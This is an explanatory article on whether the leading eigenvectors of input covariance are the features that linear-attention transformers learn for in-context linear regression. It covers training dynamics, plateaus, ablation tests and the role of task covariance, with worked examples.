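# Whether leading covariance eigenvectors reveal the features transformers use for in-context learning

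## Token covariance, features, and how to test whether they match

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to perform a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, show this ability clearly. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) gives the example of a language model that can translate an English word into Klingon after seeing a few pairs of English and Klingon words. Models trained on ordinary text are hard to analyse exactly, so much of the theory uses an artificial task that researchers can solve on paper. In some of these solvable models, the trained weights pick out the directions along which the inputs vary most. Researchers can compute these directions from the data alone, but high variance does not by itself make a direction a feature that the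 model uses.

### The regression task

The usual test bed is linear regression. Each prompt contains N worked examples and a query: (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q. Each x is a vector of d numbers, and each y is a single number, the weighted sum y = w·x. The model must output w·x_q without being given the task weights w, which are fixed within a prompt but change between prompts. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2025) draws the coordinates of w independently from a standard normal distribution and the x vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Λ.

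Because w is new each time, remembering any one w from training does not help on average, so the model has to infer w from the examples. This holds only if training includes enough different task vectors. Letey draws w from a pool of k task vectors and compares the model's error on new tasks with its error on tasks from the pool. With long prompts and a large training set, the gap between the two errors shrinks in proportion to 1 − k/d and vanishes once k exceeds d, so with a smaller pool, some of the apparent in-context learning is memorization of the training tasks.

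### Attention

An attention layer combines information from different positions in the prompt. It multiplies the token at each position by trained matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the output is a sum of the values weighted by these scores. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes the standard version for the regression task, in which a function called softmax first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A layer runs several of these units, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs.

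Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores, which makes it possible to write the prediction in one line. Take heads whose keys and queries are single numbers. For example n, head i has the key kᵢ·xₙ and the value vᵢyₙ. For the query token it has the query qᵢ·x_q. Multiplying these, averaging over the N examples and summing over heads gives

ŷ = Σᵢ vᵢ (β·kᵢ)(qᵢ·x_q), with β = (1/N) Σₙ yₙxₙ.

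All information about the task enters through β. Since yₙ = w·xₙ, β equals Λ̂w, where Λ̂ is the covariance of the examples in that prompt. Letey explains that if the trained weights together supply the inverse of the token covariance, this inverse roughly cancels Λ̂ and the answer is close to w·x_q. The vectors kᵢ and qᵢ are directions in the input space, and one might hope to match them with eigenvectors.

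The layer is called "linear" only because it has no softmax. Its prediction is still nonlinear in the input, because it multiplies three input quantities together. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) compares how a softmax layer trains on finite prompts with how a linear layer trains on infinitely long ones, for this same regression task. The linear formula is therefore somewhat relevant to ordinary attention when prompts are long.

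### Covariance and eigenvectors

A covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of coordinates elsewhere. An eigenvector e of the matrix Λ is a direction that the matrix only rescales, so Λe = λe. The eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the data along e. The leading eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the principal components as new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance.

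Suppose each input has two coordinates, a and b, with variance 5 each and covariance 4. The covariance matrix then has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It maps (1, 1) to (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The direction (1, 1), along which a and b rise and fall together, therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance.

The task weights w determine which of the two directions affects the answer. When w = (1, −1), the target is a − b, which doesn't depend on the leading eigenvector, but when w = (1, 1), the target depends on that eigenvector alone. If w is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the two directions contribute their eigenvalues, 9 and 1, to the variance of y on average. Variance therefore matches usefulness in the standard task because the experimenter chose a distribution for w that favors no direction.

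Eigenvectors also depend on units. Doubling b changes the rows of the matrix to (5, 8) and (8, 20), and the leading eigenvector rotates from 45 to about 67 degrees from the a axis. Halving the second task weight keeps the regression problem the same. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of methods for assigning charges to atoms, makes the same point by doubling a variable, and notes that the correlation matrix, which puts every variable on a common scale, gives the same components before and after. Using the correlation matrix helps less inside a network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output) as a space in which no operation singles out the coordinate axes. Standardising each coordinate therefore gives a result that depends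 on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Another difficulty arises when two eigenvalues are equal, because any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span is equally valid. Letey's tokens have the same variance in every direction, so every direction is an eigenvector, and finding that a weight vector aligns with one would be uninformative. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause similar trouble in practice because a little sampling noise can rotate the estimated eigenvectors a lot. In these cases, comparing whole subspaces is safer.

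### Three covariance matrices

The token covariance Λ describes the whole training distribution. A single prompt gives only an estimate of it, so a model that relies on Λ itself must have stored it in its weights during training.

The context covariance Λ̂ comes from the tokens of one prompt and differs from Λ because the prompt is finite. Zhang and colleagues give the expected value of Λ̂² as Λ² + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)Λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt, tr(Λ) is the sum of the eigenvalues of Λ, and I is the identity matrix. In the two-coordinate example with ten examples per prompt, the expected value is 98.1 instead of 81 along the leading eigenvector, and 2.1 instead of 1 along the other. Short prompts therefore distort the weak direction proportionally far more. A model that uses Λ̂ has to work from a new matrix for each prompt, which is a different mechanism from applying a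 stored one.

The hidden-state covariance describes a model's internal activation vectors at some layer. It can look nothing like the covariance of the inputs, though the literature does not always distinguish the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of variance on the first principal component at each layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from 65,705 activations. The share is 5.0 per cent at the embedding, where tokens enter, 59.4 per cent at layer 2, 93.3 per cent at layer 4, 64.0 per cent at layer 11, and 6.0 per cent after the final normalisation. In three untrained copies given the same text, it never goes much above 5 per cent. The dominant direction in the middle layers therefore comes from training, and findings about it are not evidence about the leading eigenvector of the input token covariance.

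### Variance, alignment and use

Whether a direction has high variance, whether the trained weights align with it, and whether the model's output depends on it are separate questions. Only the last determines whether the direction is a feature. Barez and colleagues similarly require a feature's activation to predict some concept and be causally relevant to it.

In the linear model, a head's key can align with an eigenvector even when the head adds nothing to ŷ because its value weight vᵢ is zero. Zhang and colleagues list the points at which training can stall, and some of these include heads with a zero value weight and a key or query built from the eigenvectors already learned. Someone who measured only the keys could wrongly conclude that these heads use those eigenvectors.

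The size of the weights can also be misleading. A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, but their eigenvalues are reciprocals. In the two-coordinate example, the inverse multiplies the leading direction by 1/9 and the weak direction by 1. Ranking directions by the size of the combined weights would therefore put the one with the least variance first, even though the model uses both.

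A model can also use a direction that has little variance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, and notes that principal component analysis captures only the variance. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) examines whether the dominant modes of activity in one population of neurons also drive another population. If they do, regression on the leading components should describe the communication well.

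### Testing a match

Four kinds of test bear on the question. They appear here from weakest to strongest.

**Alignment against chance.** The simplest test measures the squared cosine between a weight vector, such as a head's key, and an eigenvector, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. A random direction in d dimensions has an expected squared cosine of 1/d with any given eigenvector, because its squared components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and are equal on average. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, chance is 0.0013, so a squared cosine of 0.1 would be striking. In four dimensions, the size of one of the main simulations by Zhang and colleagues, chance is 0.25. The baseline is higher if the analyst picks the best match among several eigenvectors. In two dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared cosine of 0.82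 with the nearer of the two eigenvectors.

Even a score far above chance is not evidence that the model uses the leading eigenvectors. Random directions may also be too weak a baseline, because gradient descent builds weight updates partly from input vectors, and this alone can make trained weights lean towards high-variance directions. An untrained copy of the model is a useful additional control.

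A stronger test is to retrain the model on inputs with a different covariance Λ and check whether the weights align with the new eigenvectors. If they do, the covariance causes the alignment.

If the task weights and the initial weights have no preferred direction, rotating Λ only relabels the problem. Under plain gradient descent, the model's weights must then rotate with Λ, whatever quantity they track. The informative experiment gives the task weights a preferred direction and changes only Λ, which can separate a model that tracks variance from one that tracks usefulness for the task. This tests what training puts into the weights, but leaves open whether the output depends on the direction.

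Ablation directly tests whether a model depends on a direction. The experimenter either removes the direction from the model's input or activations and measures how much performance drops, or keeps only that direction and measures how much performance remains. Barez and colleagues treat these as tests of necessity and sufficiency, respectively, and recommend comparing both results with those for random components of the same size.

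The two-coordinate example shows why matching size is not enough. Deleting one direction from the query of a model that solves the task perfectly raises the squared error, averaged over tasks, by 9 for the leading eigenvector, 1 for the other and 5 for a random direction. In this model the added error always equals the variance removed, so a control that removed as much variance as the leading eigenvector would add just as much error.

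Published experiments use different controls for ablation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares its ablation with that of a random subspace of equal dimension, in a residual stream of d = 5,120 dimensions. A random k-dimensional subspace contains only about k/d of the squared length, much less than the subspace under study. The paper acknowledges this gap and that it drew only one random subspace. *DecodeShare* (2026) matches its controls in both dimension and removed energy, because removing any high-energy subspace can be harmful in general. This design is better for testing leading eigenvectors, which have high energy by definition.

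Keeping only some components and removing a single one can also lead to different conclusions about which components matter. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studies a recurrent network that controls where an agent stops along a track. Keeping the first four principal components is enough to track location, though with impaired performance, and full performance requires fifteen. The sixth component holds only 4.1 per cent of the variance, yet clamping it to a fixed value cuts performance without a cue by 93 per cent.

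Several technical choices can make an ablation misleading. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applied two versions of the same head ablation at different points inside the layer. Their effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common. The same paper shows a floor effect. GPT-2 small gets 0 per cent of an arithmetic task right, so ablation cannot lower its accuracy, but the log-probability of the right answer can still fall. To judge the size of a subspace's effect, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proposes comparing it with the effect of replacing the model's entire state at that point.

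A successful ablation can show that a model uses a direction without showing which features the direction represents. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) removed the leading components of activations averaged by character count and found a large effect only where the next token was a line break, which is good evidence that these components have a specific role. But according to the paper, a subspace found by principal component analysis may also contain many other features. A null result is ambiguous too, because another pathway may have compensated for the ablation.

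**Behaviour outside the training distribution.** The last test keeps the trained model fixed and changes the covariance of the test prompts. A model that has stored the inverse of Λ should fail predictably. Suppose we swap the eigenvalues 9 and 1 in the example. With long prompts, the model's answer is nine times too small along one eigenvector and nine times too large along the other, and its mean squared error is about 577. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 10, and ordinary least squares would still be exact because it computes the inverse from the prompt.

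Trained models show failures of this general kind. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes transformers that fail where ordinary least squares does well, and notes that they were trained on one fixed input distribution. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) draws a new variance for each coordinate in every training sequence, uniformly between 0 and 2, so there is no single input covariance for the weights to encode. It reports that the model then handles shifted inputs better.

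What a failure can reveal depends on the kind of shift. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists inputs confined to a subspace, skewed covariances with randomly oriented eigenvectors, shifted means and randomly changing covariances. One of the tests in the uncertainty paper multiplies the variance of standard normal inputs by four in every direction. A failure on that test would concern scale, because the variance stays equal in all directions. Swapping eigenvalues between eigenvectors keeps the total variance constant and gives a predicted size and sign for the error along each eigenvector. Few rival explanations would match those predictions by chance.

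## Linear attention solved exactly: heads learn eigenvectors in order of variance

The best evidence that leading eigenvectors can be a model's features comes from the regression task with linear attention described above. Zhang and colleagues identified every function at which training can stall in this model, and followed individual heads from one such point to the next. If training stops at one of these points, the output depends only on the few leading eigenvectors learned so far, so the directions with the most variance are also the ones the heads align with and the model uses. This result requires small initial weights, tasks that favour no direction, and separate key and query weights, and the relationship changes when training runs to the end.

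### The training equations

The prediction ŷ = Σᵢ vᵢ (β·kᵢ)(qᵢ·x_q) depends on the weights only through the combined matrix A = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢqᵢᵀ, since ŷ = βᵀA x_q. Zhang and colleagues train on the squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each head i then obeys three equations:

τ dvᵢ/dt = kᵢᵀ G qᵢ

τ dkᵢ/dt = vᵢ G qᵢ

τ dqᵢ/dt = vᵢ Gᵀ kᵢ

where G = Λ² − E[Λ̂²] A Λ.

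The constant τ only sets the unit of time. The matrix G is the same for every head and represents what the model still has to learn. Its first term comes from the correlation between β and the correct answer, and its second from the correlation between β and the model's current answer. At the start of training, A is close to zero, so G is close to Λ².

The initial gradient along each eigenvector scales with the square of its variance. The correct answer is w·x_q and β is Λ̂w, so averaging β(w·x_q)x_qᵀ over prompts gives Λ·I·Λ. The first Λ comes from the examples, the identity is the task covariance, and the second Λ comes from the query. A direction with half the variance therefore starts with a quarter of the gradient. A different task covariance would replace the identity, and the order of learning can also change.

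The formula for ŷ leaves out several blocks of the full attention matrices. Zhang and colleagues initialize these blocks to zero and prove that they stay zero because the distribution of w is symmetric about zero. The proof fails if some prompts share a fixed w, and the prediction then gains extra terms.

### Fixed points

Training stalls wherever all three gradients vanish. Write λⱼ for the eigenvalues of Λ in descending order and eⱼ for the eigenvectors. For any set S of eigenvectors there is a fixed point at which

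A = Σ_{j∈S} gⱼ eⱼeⱼᵀ, with gⱼ = 1 / (λⱼ + (λⱼ + tr Λ)/N).

Here gⱼ is the gain that the model applies along eⱼ. Substituting this A into G leaves only the sum of λⱼ²eⱼeⱼᵀ over the eigenvectors outside S. Learned eigenvectors therefore disappear from the gradient, and a head whose key and query lie entirely in their span receives no further gradient.

Each eigenvector is either in S or not, so there are 2ᵈ such functions in d dimensions. When training starts from small weights, the model visits only d + 1 of them (five of the sixteen when d = 4). S starts as the empty set, then becomes {e₁}, then {e₁, e₂}, and so on up to the full set. The loss stays nearly flat while the model is near one of these functions and falls steeply as it moves to the next. All except the last are unstable, so training eventually leaves them.

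The loss at a fixed point is tr Λ − Σ_{j∈S} λⱼ²gⱼ. Each learned eigenvector lowers the loss separately, by λⱼ when prompts are long. The loss on a plateau is then the sum of the eigenvalues the model has yet to learn.

### How a head aligns with an eigenvector

While all weights are small, the key and query of a head drive each other's growth through Λ². Zhang and colleagues solve this stage. If v is positive, k − q shrinks and the component of k + q along eⱼ grows by a factor of exp(λⱼ²s), where s is the time integral of v divided by τ. If v is negative, the key and query grow in opposite directions, and the product vkqᵀ is the same.

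The paper's main simulation uses eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. By the time the component along e₁ has grown a hundredfold, the others have grown by factors of about 13, 3.2 and 1.3. If the key and query began equal, with the same component along every eigenvector, their squared cosine with e₁ has risen from 0.25 to 0.98. This alignment depends heavily on the gap between eigenvalues. If the second eigenvalue were 0.39 instead of 0.3, the component along e₂ would have grown 80-fold and the squared cosine with e₁ would be only 0.61.

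Once a key has aligned, a single number describes the head. Training keeps the differences between v², |k|² and |q|² constant, so if all three start near zero they remain nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues therefore set k = q = veⱼ, and the three equations reduce to

τ dv/dt = λⱼ²v²(1 − v³/gⱼ).

Growth stops when v³ reaches the gain gⱼ. While v is small, the equation is close to τ dv/dt = λⱼ²v². The square of v appears because a head's output multiplies three weights, and the gradient on one of them is the product of the other two. Starting from v₀, the solution is v₀/(1 − λⱼ²v₀t/τ), which stays small for a long time and then rises sharply at around t = τ/(λⱼ²v₀), so the waiting time scales as 1/λ². One factor of λ comes from the examples and the other from the query, as in the gradient.

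The same growth law explains why usually only one head learns each eigenvector. Suppose two heads have both aligned with e₁, with value weights of 0.010 and 0.008. When the larger weight rises sharply, the formula gives only 0.04 for the smaller one. The head with the larger weight then fits e₁, which removes e₁ from G, so the other head can grow only along the remaining eigenvectors.

Small initial weights are essential because they give a head time to align before it starts to affect the output. Zhang and colleagues varied the initial scale from 0.02 to 0.8 and found that larger values shorten all the plateaus. At the largest scale, the loss decays smoothly. They note that initial weights in practice often fall between these two regimes.

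*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives the same order differently. It divides the heads into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. A dormant head's utility is the correlation between its output and the error left by the active heads. For a fixed total size of the weights, utility is highest when the key and query both lie along the highest-variance eigenvector that no active head has learned, and its maximum is proportional to λ². The first dormant head to accumulate enough utility becomes active, and the active heads then minimise the loss. The resulting strength along each eigenvector is 1/(tr Λ + (N + 1)λ), which equals gⱼ/N. The factor of N arises because this model sums over the examples, whereas the other model averages over them. The paper gives only a lower bound on the time of each jump, again proportional to 1/λ²,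 because it treats alignment as instantaneous.

The fixed points and their losses are exact, but both derivations approximate the path between them by assuming that one head is perfectly aligned and the dormant heads are exactly zero. Kunin and colleagues prove that their scheme matches gradient flow for a simpler class of networks and leave the general case open. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which applies the same training equations to a different optimizer, notes that a full analysis may have to decompose every key and query along all the eigenvectors. Simulations support the approximation, with plateaus at the predicted losses and value weights that closely follow the reduced equation.

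### The four-dimensional case

The main simulation in the first version of the paper has d = 4, N = 32 and five heads. The eigenvalues sum to 1, so the loss starts at about 1, the error of a model that always outputs zero. The formulas above give the following values as the model learns each eigenvector.

| Eigenvalue λ | 1/λ² | Loss after learning it | Final gain g | λ × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
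| 0.4 | 6.25 | 0.64 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 0.38 | 2.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.21 | 4.21 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.13 | 7.44 | 0.74 |

The published version uses 31 examples per prompt and four heads, which changes the final loss to 0.14 and leaves the other losses unchanged to two decimal places.

If the starting weights are equal, the last eigenvector takes 16 times as long to learn as the first. The plateaus do not follow this ratio exactly, because v₀ is the head's weight at the start of its own plateau, which depends on the random initial weights and on the training up to that point. Zhang and colleagues use this dependence to explain why the timing of later drops varies more between runs.

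The loss never reaches zero because 32 examples give only a noisy estimate of the task. As a result, the model recovers on average 90 per cent of the component of w along e₁ but only 74 per cent of the component along e₄, where the noise is larger relative to the variance (last column).

Stopping training early gives principal component regression. With long prompts, a model that has learned m eigenvectors outputs the sum of (w·eⱼ)(eⱼ·x_q) over the first m. Suppose w has components 1, −1, 2 and 1 along the four eigenvectors and the query has component 1 along each, so the correct output is 3. The model outputs 0 at first, then 1, 0, 2 and 3 after the successive drops in loss. The second drop makes the prediction for this query worse, though every drop reduces the average error over tasks.

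Principal component regression on the examples in the prompt would use the eigenvectors of the context covariance Λ̂, whereas the attention layer applies its stored eigenvectors of Λ to every prompt.

A model stopped on the third plateau would also pass the ablation test. Changing the query or β along e₃ or e₄ has no effect on its output, while the theory predicts that removing e₁ raises the loss by 0.36 and removing e₂ raises it by 0.26. For this model at this stage of training, the two leading eigenvectors are exactly the features.

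### Merged keys and queries

Much of the theory simplifies attention further by replacing each head's key and query matrices with their product, a single d × d matrix Uᵢ. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) still makes this simplification. With at least d heads, a model with separate key and query matrices can express every prediction that the merged model can, so the differences between them come from training.

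Zhang and colleagues show that the merged model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the d² products of an entry of β and an entry of x_q. Training has only two kinds of fixed point, zero and the best solution, so the loss has one plateau and one steep drop. Because the network has two layers of weights instead of three, small weights grow exponentially, and the plateau lasts about (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w₀), where w₀ is the initial size of a layer. For a starting size of 0.01 and the four eigenvalues above, this is about 24τ, compared with an estimated 625τ for the first plateau with separate weights.

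Zhang and colleagues derive a conservation law which implies that, when the merged model starts from small weights, the matrices Uᵢ of its eight heads are nearly multiples of one another. No head therefore corresponds to an eigenvector. During the plateau, the matrix the heads share up to scale is proportional to Λ², so its strengths along the four eigenvectors are in the ratio 16 : 9 : 4 : 1. By the end of training, they are proportional to the gains in the table and their order has reversed, so ranking directions by their strength in the weights would give opposite results early and late in training.

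Merging removes the series of plateaus and the match between heads and eigenvectors, but variance still affects how fast the merged model learns each direction. If the value weights stay fixed after the drop, the training equations imply that the strength along eⱼ approaches its final value at a rate proportional to λⱼ²/gⱼ. This rate is about 50 times higher for the first eigenvector than for the fourth.

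When every direction has the same variance, Zhang and colleagues can solve the merged model completely. The strength of its response follows a logistic curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off. This case has no leading eigenvector, so it provides no evidence about the order in which eigenvectors are learned.

A logistic solution for each eigenvector separately is possible with unequal variances, at the price of a stronger assumption. Suppose that the task covariance has the same eigenvectors as Λ, that the combined matrix A starts out diagonal in that basis, and that each eigenvector has its own pair of equal weights whose product is the gain g. For long prompts the gain obeys

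τ dg/dt = 2cλ²g(1 − λg),

where c is the variance of the task weights along that eigenvector. The gain rises along a logistic curve to 1/λ, at a rate set by cλ². If c is the same for every eigenvector, the leading ones come first, as before.

Such a model cannot serve as evidence for alignment, because its starting assumption only allows weights that point along an eigenvector. Zhang and colleagues provide a real test by simulating heads that start in random directions and turn towards the eigenvectors during training. Similarly, according to Kunin and colleagues, stepwise learning in ordinary linear networks was first shown by Saxe and colleagues for weights already aligned with the task, but it also occurs without that alignment when the initial weights are very small.

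### Heads with several keys and queries

In practical transformers, a head's key and query have many coordinates. For the regression task, a head of rank R has R key vectors and R query vectors, all sharing one value weight. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with d = 8, nine heads, and eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/8.

At rank one, the loss plateaued after the model had learned 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 7 eigenvectors. At rank two, the conspicuous plateaus came after 0, 2, 4 and 6, and at rank four only after 0 and 4, with brief pauses or none in between. The model therefore learns eigenvectors in groups of R, where R is the rank. At rank four, the loss formula gives a loss of about 0.35 at the second plateau, after the model has learned four of the eight eigenvectors.

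Heads learn eigenvectors in groups because the keys and queries in each head share one value weight. A head learns the first eigenvector in its group slowly because all its weights start near zero. Once it has, its value weight is large and multiplies the gradients of its other keys and queries, so they grow much faster than those of a head that hasn't learned any eigenvectors. Higher-variance directions still come first within a group, but early stopping cleanly separates learned from unlearned eigenvectors only when the number learned is a multiple of R.

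When a head learns a group of eigenvectors, an analyst should compare them with the head's combined key-query matrix, or the subspace it acts on, rather than with individual key vectors. Applying one rotation to the head's R key vectors as a set, and the same rotation to its R query vectors, changes neither the output nor the form of the training equations. Individual key vectors therefore need not match individual eigenvectors, even when the head as a whole uses exactly the R expected ones.

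Softmax can also produce mixtures. In a different solvable model, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that the heads learn the eigenvectors of a covariance in order, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. With ordinary softmax, however, they learn signed sums of all the eigenvectors, and they tend to learn single directions only when the attention scores are normalised differently. Heads can therefore learn eigenvectors in this order even when individual heads don't match individual eigenvectors.

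### At convergence

If training runs to convergence, the model learns every eigenvector, and A becomes the inverse of Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N. As prompts get longer, A approaches Λ⁻¹, the matrix needed for least squares. Separate and merged weights reach the same solution.

Researchers knew this final solution before they understood how training reaches it. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) recounts that Ahn, Cheng, Daneshmand and Sra characterised the optimal weights for linear attention in 2023 without proving that training reaches them. Ruiqi Zhang, Frei and Bartlett then proved convergence. Their analysis covered a single head with merged keys and queries, so it could not show different heads learning different eigenvectors.

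The gain along each eigenvector at convergence is roughly 1/λ. In the four-dimensional case, the gain is 2.25 for the largest eigenvalue and 7.4 for the smallest. The heads' value weights are the cube roots of these gains, 1.31 and 1.95. The head for the direction of least variance ends up with the largest weights because β is weakest along that direction.

Ranking the heads by ablation gives the opposite order. The loss formula holds for any set of eigenvectors, so it also predicts the effect of deleting a single head from the trained model. Deleting the head for e₁ adds 0.36 to the loss, and deleting the head for e₄ adds 0.07. But the trained model uses all four directions, so an eigenvector's rank no longer shows whether the model uses it, though it still shows which directions the model learned first.

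At this point, the heads don't even have to match individual eigenvectors. Two heads with value weights of 1 can replace the heads for e₁ and e₄. In coordinates along e₁ and e₄, one has key and query both equal to (1.06, 1.93), and the other has both equal to (1.06, −1.93). Their contributions along e₁ and e₄ add up to the same gains, 2.25 and 7.44, and the cross terms cancel, so every prediction is unchanged. But each key now has a squared cosine of 0.23 with e₁ and 0.77 with e₄.

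Zhang and colleagues prove that the aligned arrangement has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that compute the same function. In this example the sum is only slightly smaller, 16.6 instead of 17.2 for the two heads after rescaling v, k and q to equal size. The alignment in their simulations therefore comes more from the path training takes from small initial weights than from anything the final function requires. A trained model with unaligned keys could use the same directions.

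Zhang and colleagues require enough heads to cover all d dimensions, so that the model can learn every eigenvector. With fewer heads, A has limited rank, and finding the best A becomes a standard low-rank approximation problem. For tasks with no preferred direction, the solution keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so these would remain the only features however long training ran. In the four-dimensional case, a model with two rank-one heads would reach its lowest possible loss, 0.38, by using only e₁ and e₂.

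## When the task or the optimizer selects other directions

The order in which linear attention learns eigenvectors depends on the tasks as well as the inputs. In the calculation for the standard task, the early gradient was Λ·I·Λ, where the identity I was the task covariance. A different task covariance can make the model learn a low-variance direction first, or never use the leading eigenvector. A different optimizer can also stop the model from learning the eigenvectors one by one, even if the tasks favour no direction.

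### The same model with a general task covariance

The calculation in this part keeps the linear attention model, the normally distributed inputs and the squared error, and changes one assumption. The task weights w now have mean zero and covariance S instead of the identity. Training depends on two averages over prompts. One is the correlation between β, the model's summary of the examples, and the correct answer:

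E[β(w·x_q)x_qᵀ] = E[Λ̂] E[wwᵀ] E[x_q x_qᵀ] = ΛSΛ.

The other is the covariance of β itself:

E[ββᵀ] = E[Λ̂SΛ̂] = (1 + 1/N)ΛSΛ + (tr(SΛ)/N)Λ.

The second line follows from writing Λ̂ as the average of the N matrices xₙxₙᵀ and multiplying out. Each pair of different examples contributes ΛSΛ. Each example paired with itself contributes 2ΛSΛ + tr(SΛ)Λ, by the standard formula for fourth moments of a normal distribution.

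The three training equations keep their form, but now G = ΛSΛ − E[Λ̂SΛ̂]AΛ. At the start A is close to zero, so G is close to ΛSΛ. This matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so its singular directions are its eigenvectors. A head's key and query therefore grow fastest along the leading eigenvector of ΛSΛ, instead of that of Λ² as before. With merged weights, the whole matrix grows roughly in proportion to ΛSΛ during the plateau.

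The merged model reaches its optimum when G = 0. Solving for A gives

A = [(1 + 1/N)SΛ + (tr(SΛ)/N)I]⁻¹ S.

When S = I, this becomes the inverse of Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N, which is the published solution, and ΛSΛ becomes Λ². *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) provides a partial check for other values of S. It applies linear attention to fixed, isotropic features of the input (features with equal variance in every direction) and uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. With many training prompts and no weight decay, the systematic part of the learned matrix is proportional to S[S + cI]⁻¹, where c shrinks as prompts get longer. The formula above has the same shape when Λ = I.

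### Two counterexamples

Let Λ = diag(4, 1), so the leading eigenvector e₁ carries 80 per cent of the input variance. The table gives the predictions for four task covariances. The final gains are for long prompts.

| Task covariance S | ΛSΛ | Variance of y from e₁ and e₂ | Learned first | Final gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | diag(16, 1) | 4 and 1 | e₁ | 0.25 and 1 |
| diag(0.1, 1) | diag(1.6, 1) | 0.4 and 1 | e₁ | 0.25 and 1 |
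| diag(0.04, 1) | diag(0.64, 1) | 0.16 and 1 | e₂ | 0.25 and 1 |
| diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | 0 and 1 | e₂ | 0 and 1 |

With S = diag(0.04, 1), the model learns the low-variance direction, e₂, first. If the heads start with equal weights, the model takes about 1.6 times as long to learn e₁ as e₂. For long prompts, the loss starts at 1.16, drops to 0.16 when the model learns e₂, and reaches zero only when it learns e₁. If training stopped on the second plateau, the model would use only the low-variance direction.

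The task covariance also affects the trained model when prompts are short. With 32 examples and S = I, the optimal model recovers 93 per cent of w along e₁ and 84 per cent along e₂. With S = diag(0.04, 1), it recovers 80 per cent along e₁ and 94 per cent along e₂. Noise in the examples now reduces recovery more along the leading eigenvector, e₁, because the tasks have so little signal there.

With S = diag(0, 1), the optimal matrix is diag(0, N/(N + 2)), so the gain along the leading eigenvector e₁ is zero for every prompt length. Deleting the query's component along e₁ removes 80 per cent of the input variance without changing any prediction.

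In this example, training on finite prompts shrinks any initial weight on e₁. Although w has no component along e₁, β has one by chance, with variance 4/N, and using it would only add noise. With infinitely long prompts, this noise disappears and training no longer shrinks the initial weight.

In the second row of the table, where S = diag(0.1, 1), the model learns e₁ first even though e₂ accounts for more of the variance of y, so usefulness for the task does not determine the order either. The initial gradient along an eigenvector is sλ², where s is the task variance in that direction, while the contribution to the variance of y is only sλ. In this example, the model learns the leading eigenvector first whenever its task variance is more than 1/16 of the other's, but that eigenvector contributes more to the variance of y only when the ratio exceeds 1/4. Input variance therefore strongly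 influences the order, and only a fairly extreme task distribution reverses it.

A model with a single rank-one head can switch away from the first direction it learns. For S = diag(0.1, 1) and long prompts, the head first settles on e₁. This point is unstable because using e₂ alone would lower the loss by 1 instead of 0.4, and further training moves the head to e₂. A model with two heads would keep both directions.

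In all of these examples, S and Λ have the same eigenvectors. When their eigenvectors differ, the model can learn directions that are not eigenvectors of Λ. Suppose that every task vector is a multiple of (1, 1). The leading eigenvector of ΛSΛ is then proportional to (4, 1), and a key pointing in that direction early in training has a squared cosine of 0.94 with e₁. But the optimal matrix is a multiple of S, so its only direction is (1, 1), which has a squared cosine of 0.5 with e₁, the average for a random direction in two dimensions. The keys would therefore closely match an eigenvector of Λ early in training, but the match would later disappear.

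### Tasks confined to a subspace

Real tasks may share structure, so that their weights vary along only a few directions. Suppose S has rank r, and the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the space that the task vectors span. As prompts get longer, A tends to U(UᵀΛU)⁻¹Uᵀ, which depends on this space but not on how much the tasks vary along each direction within it. When Λ = I, this limit is the projection onto the space, but the relative task variances still affect the order of learning because ΛSΛ = S.

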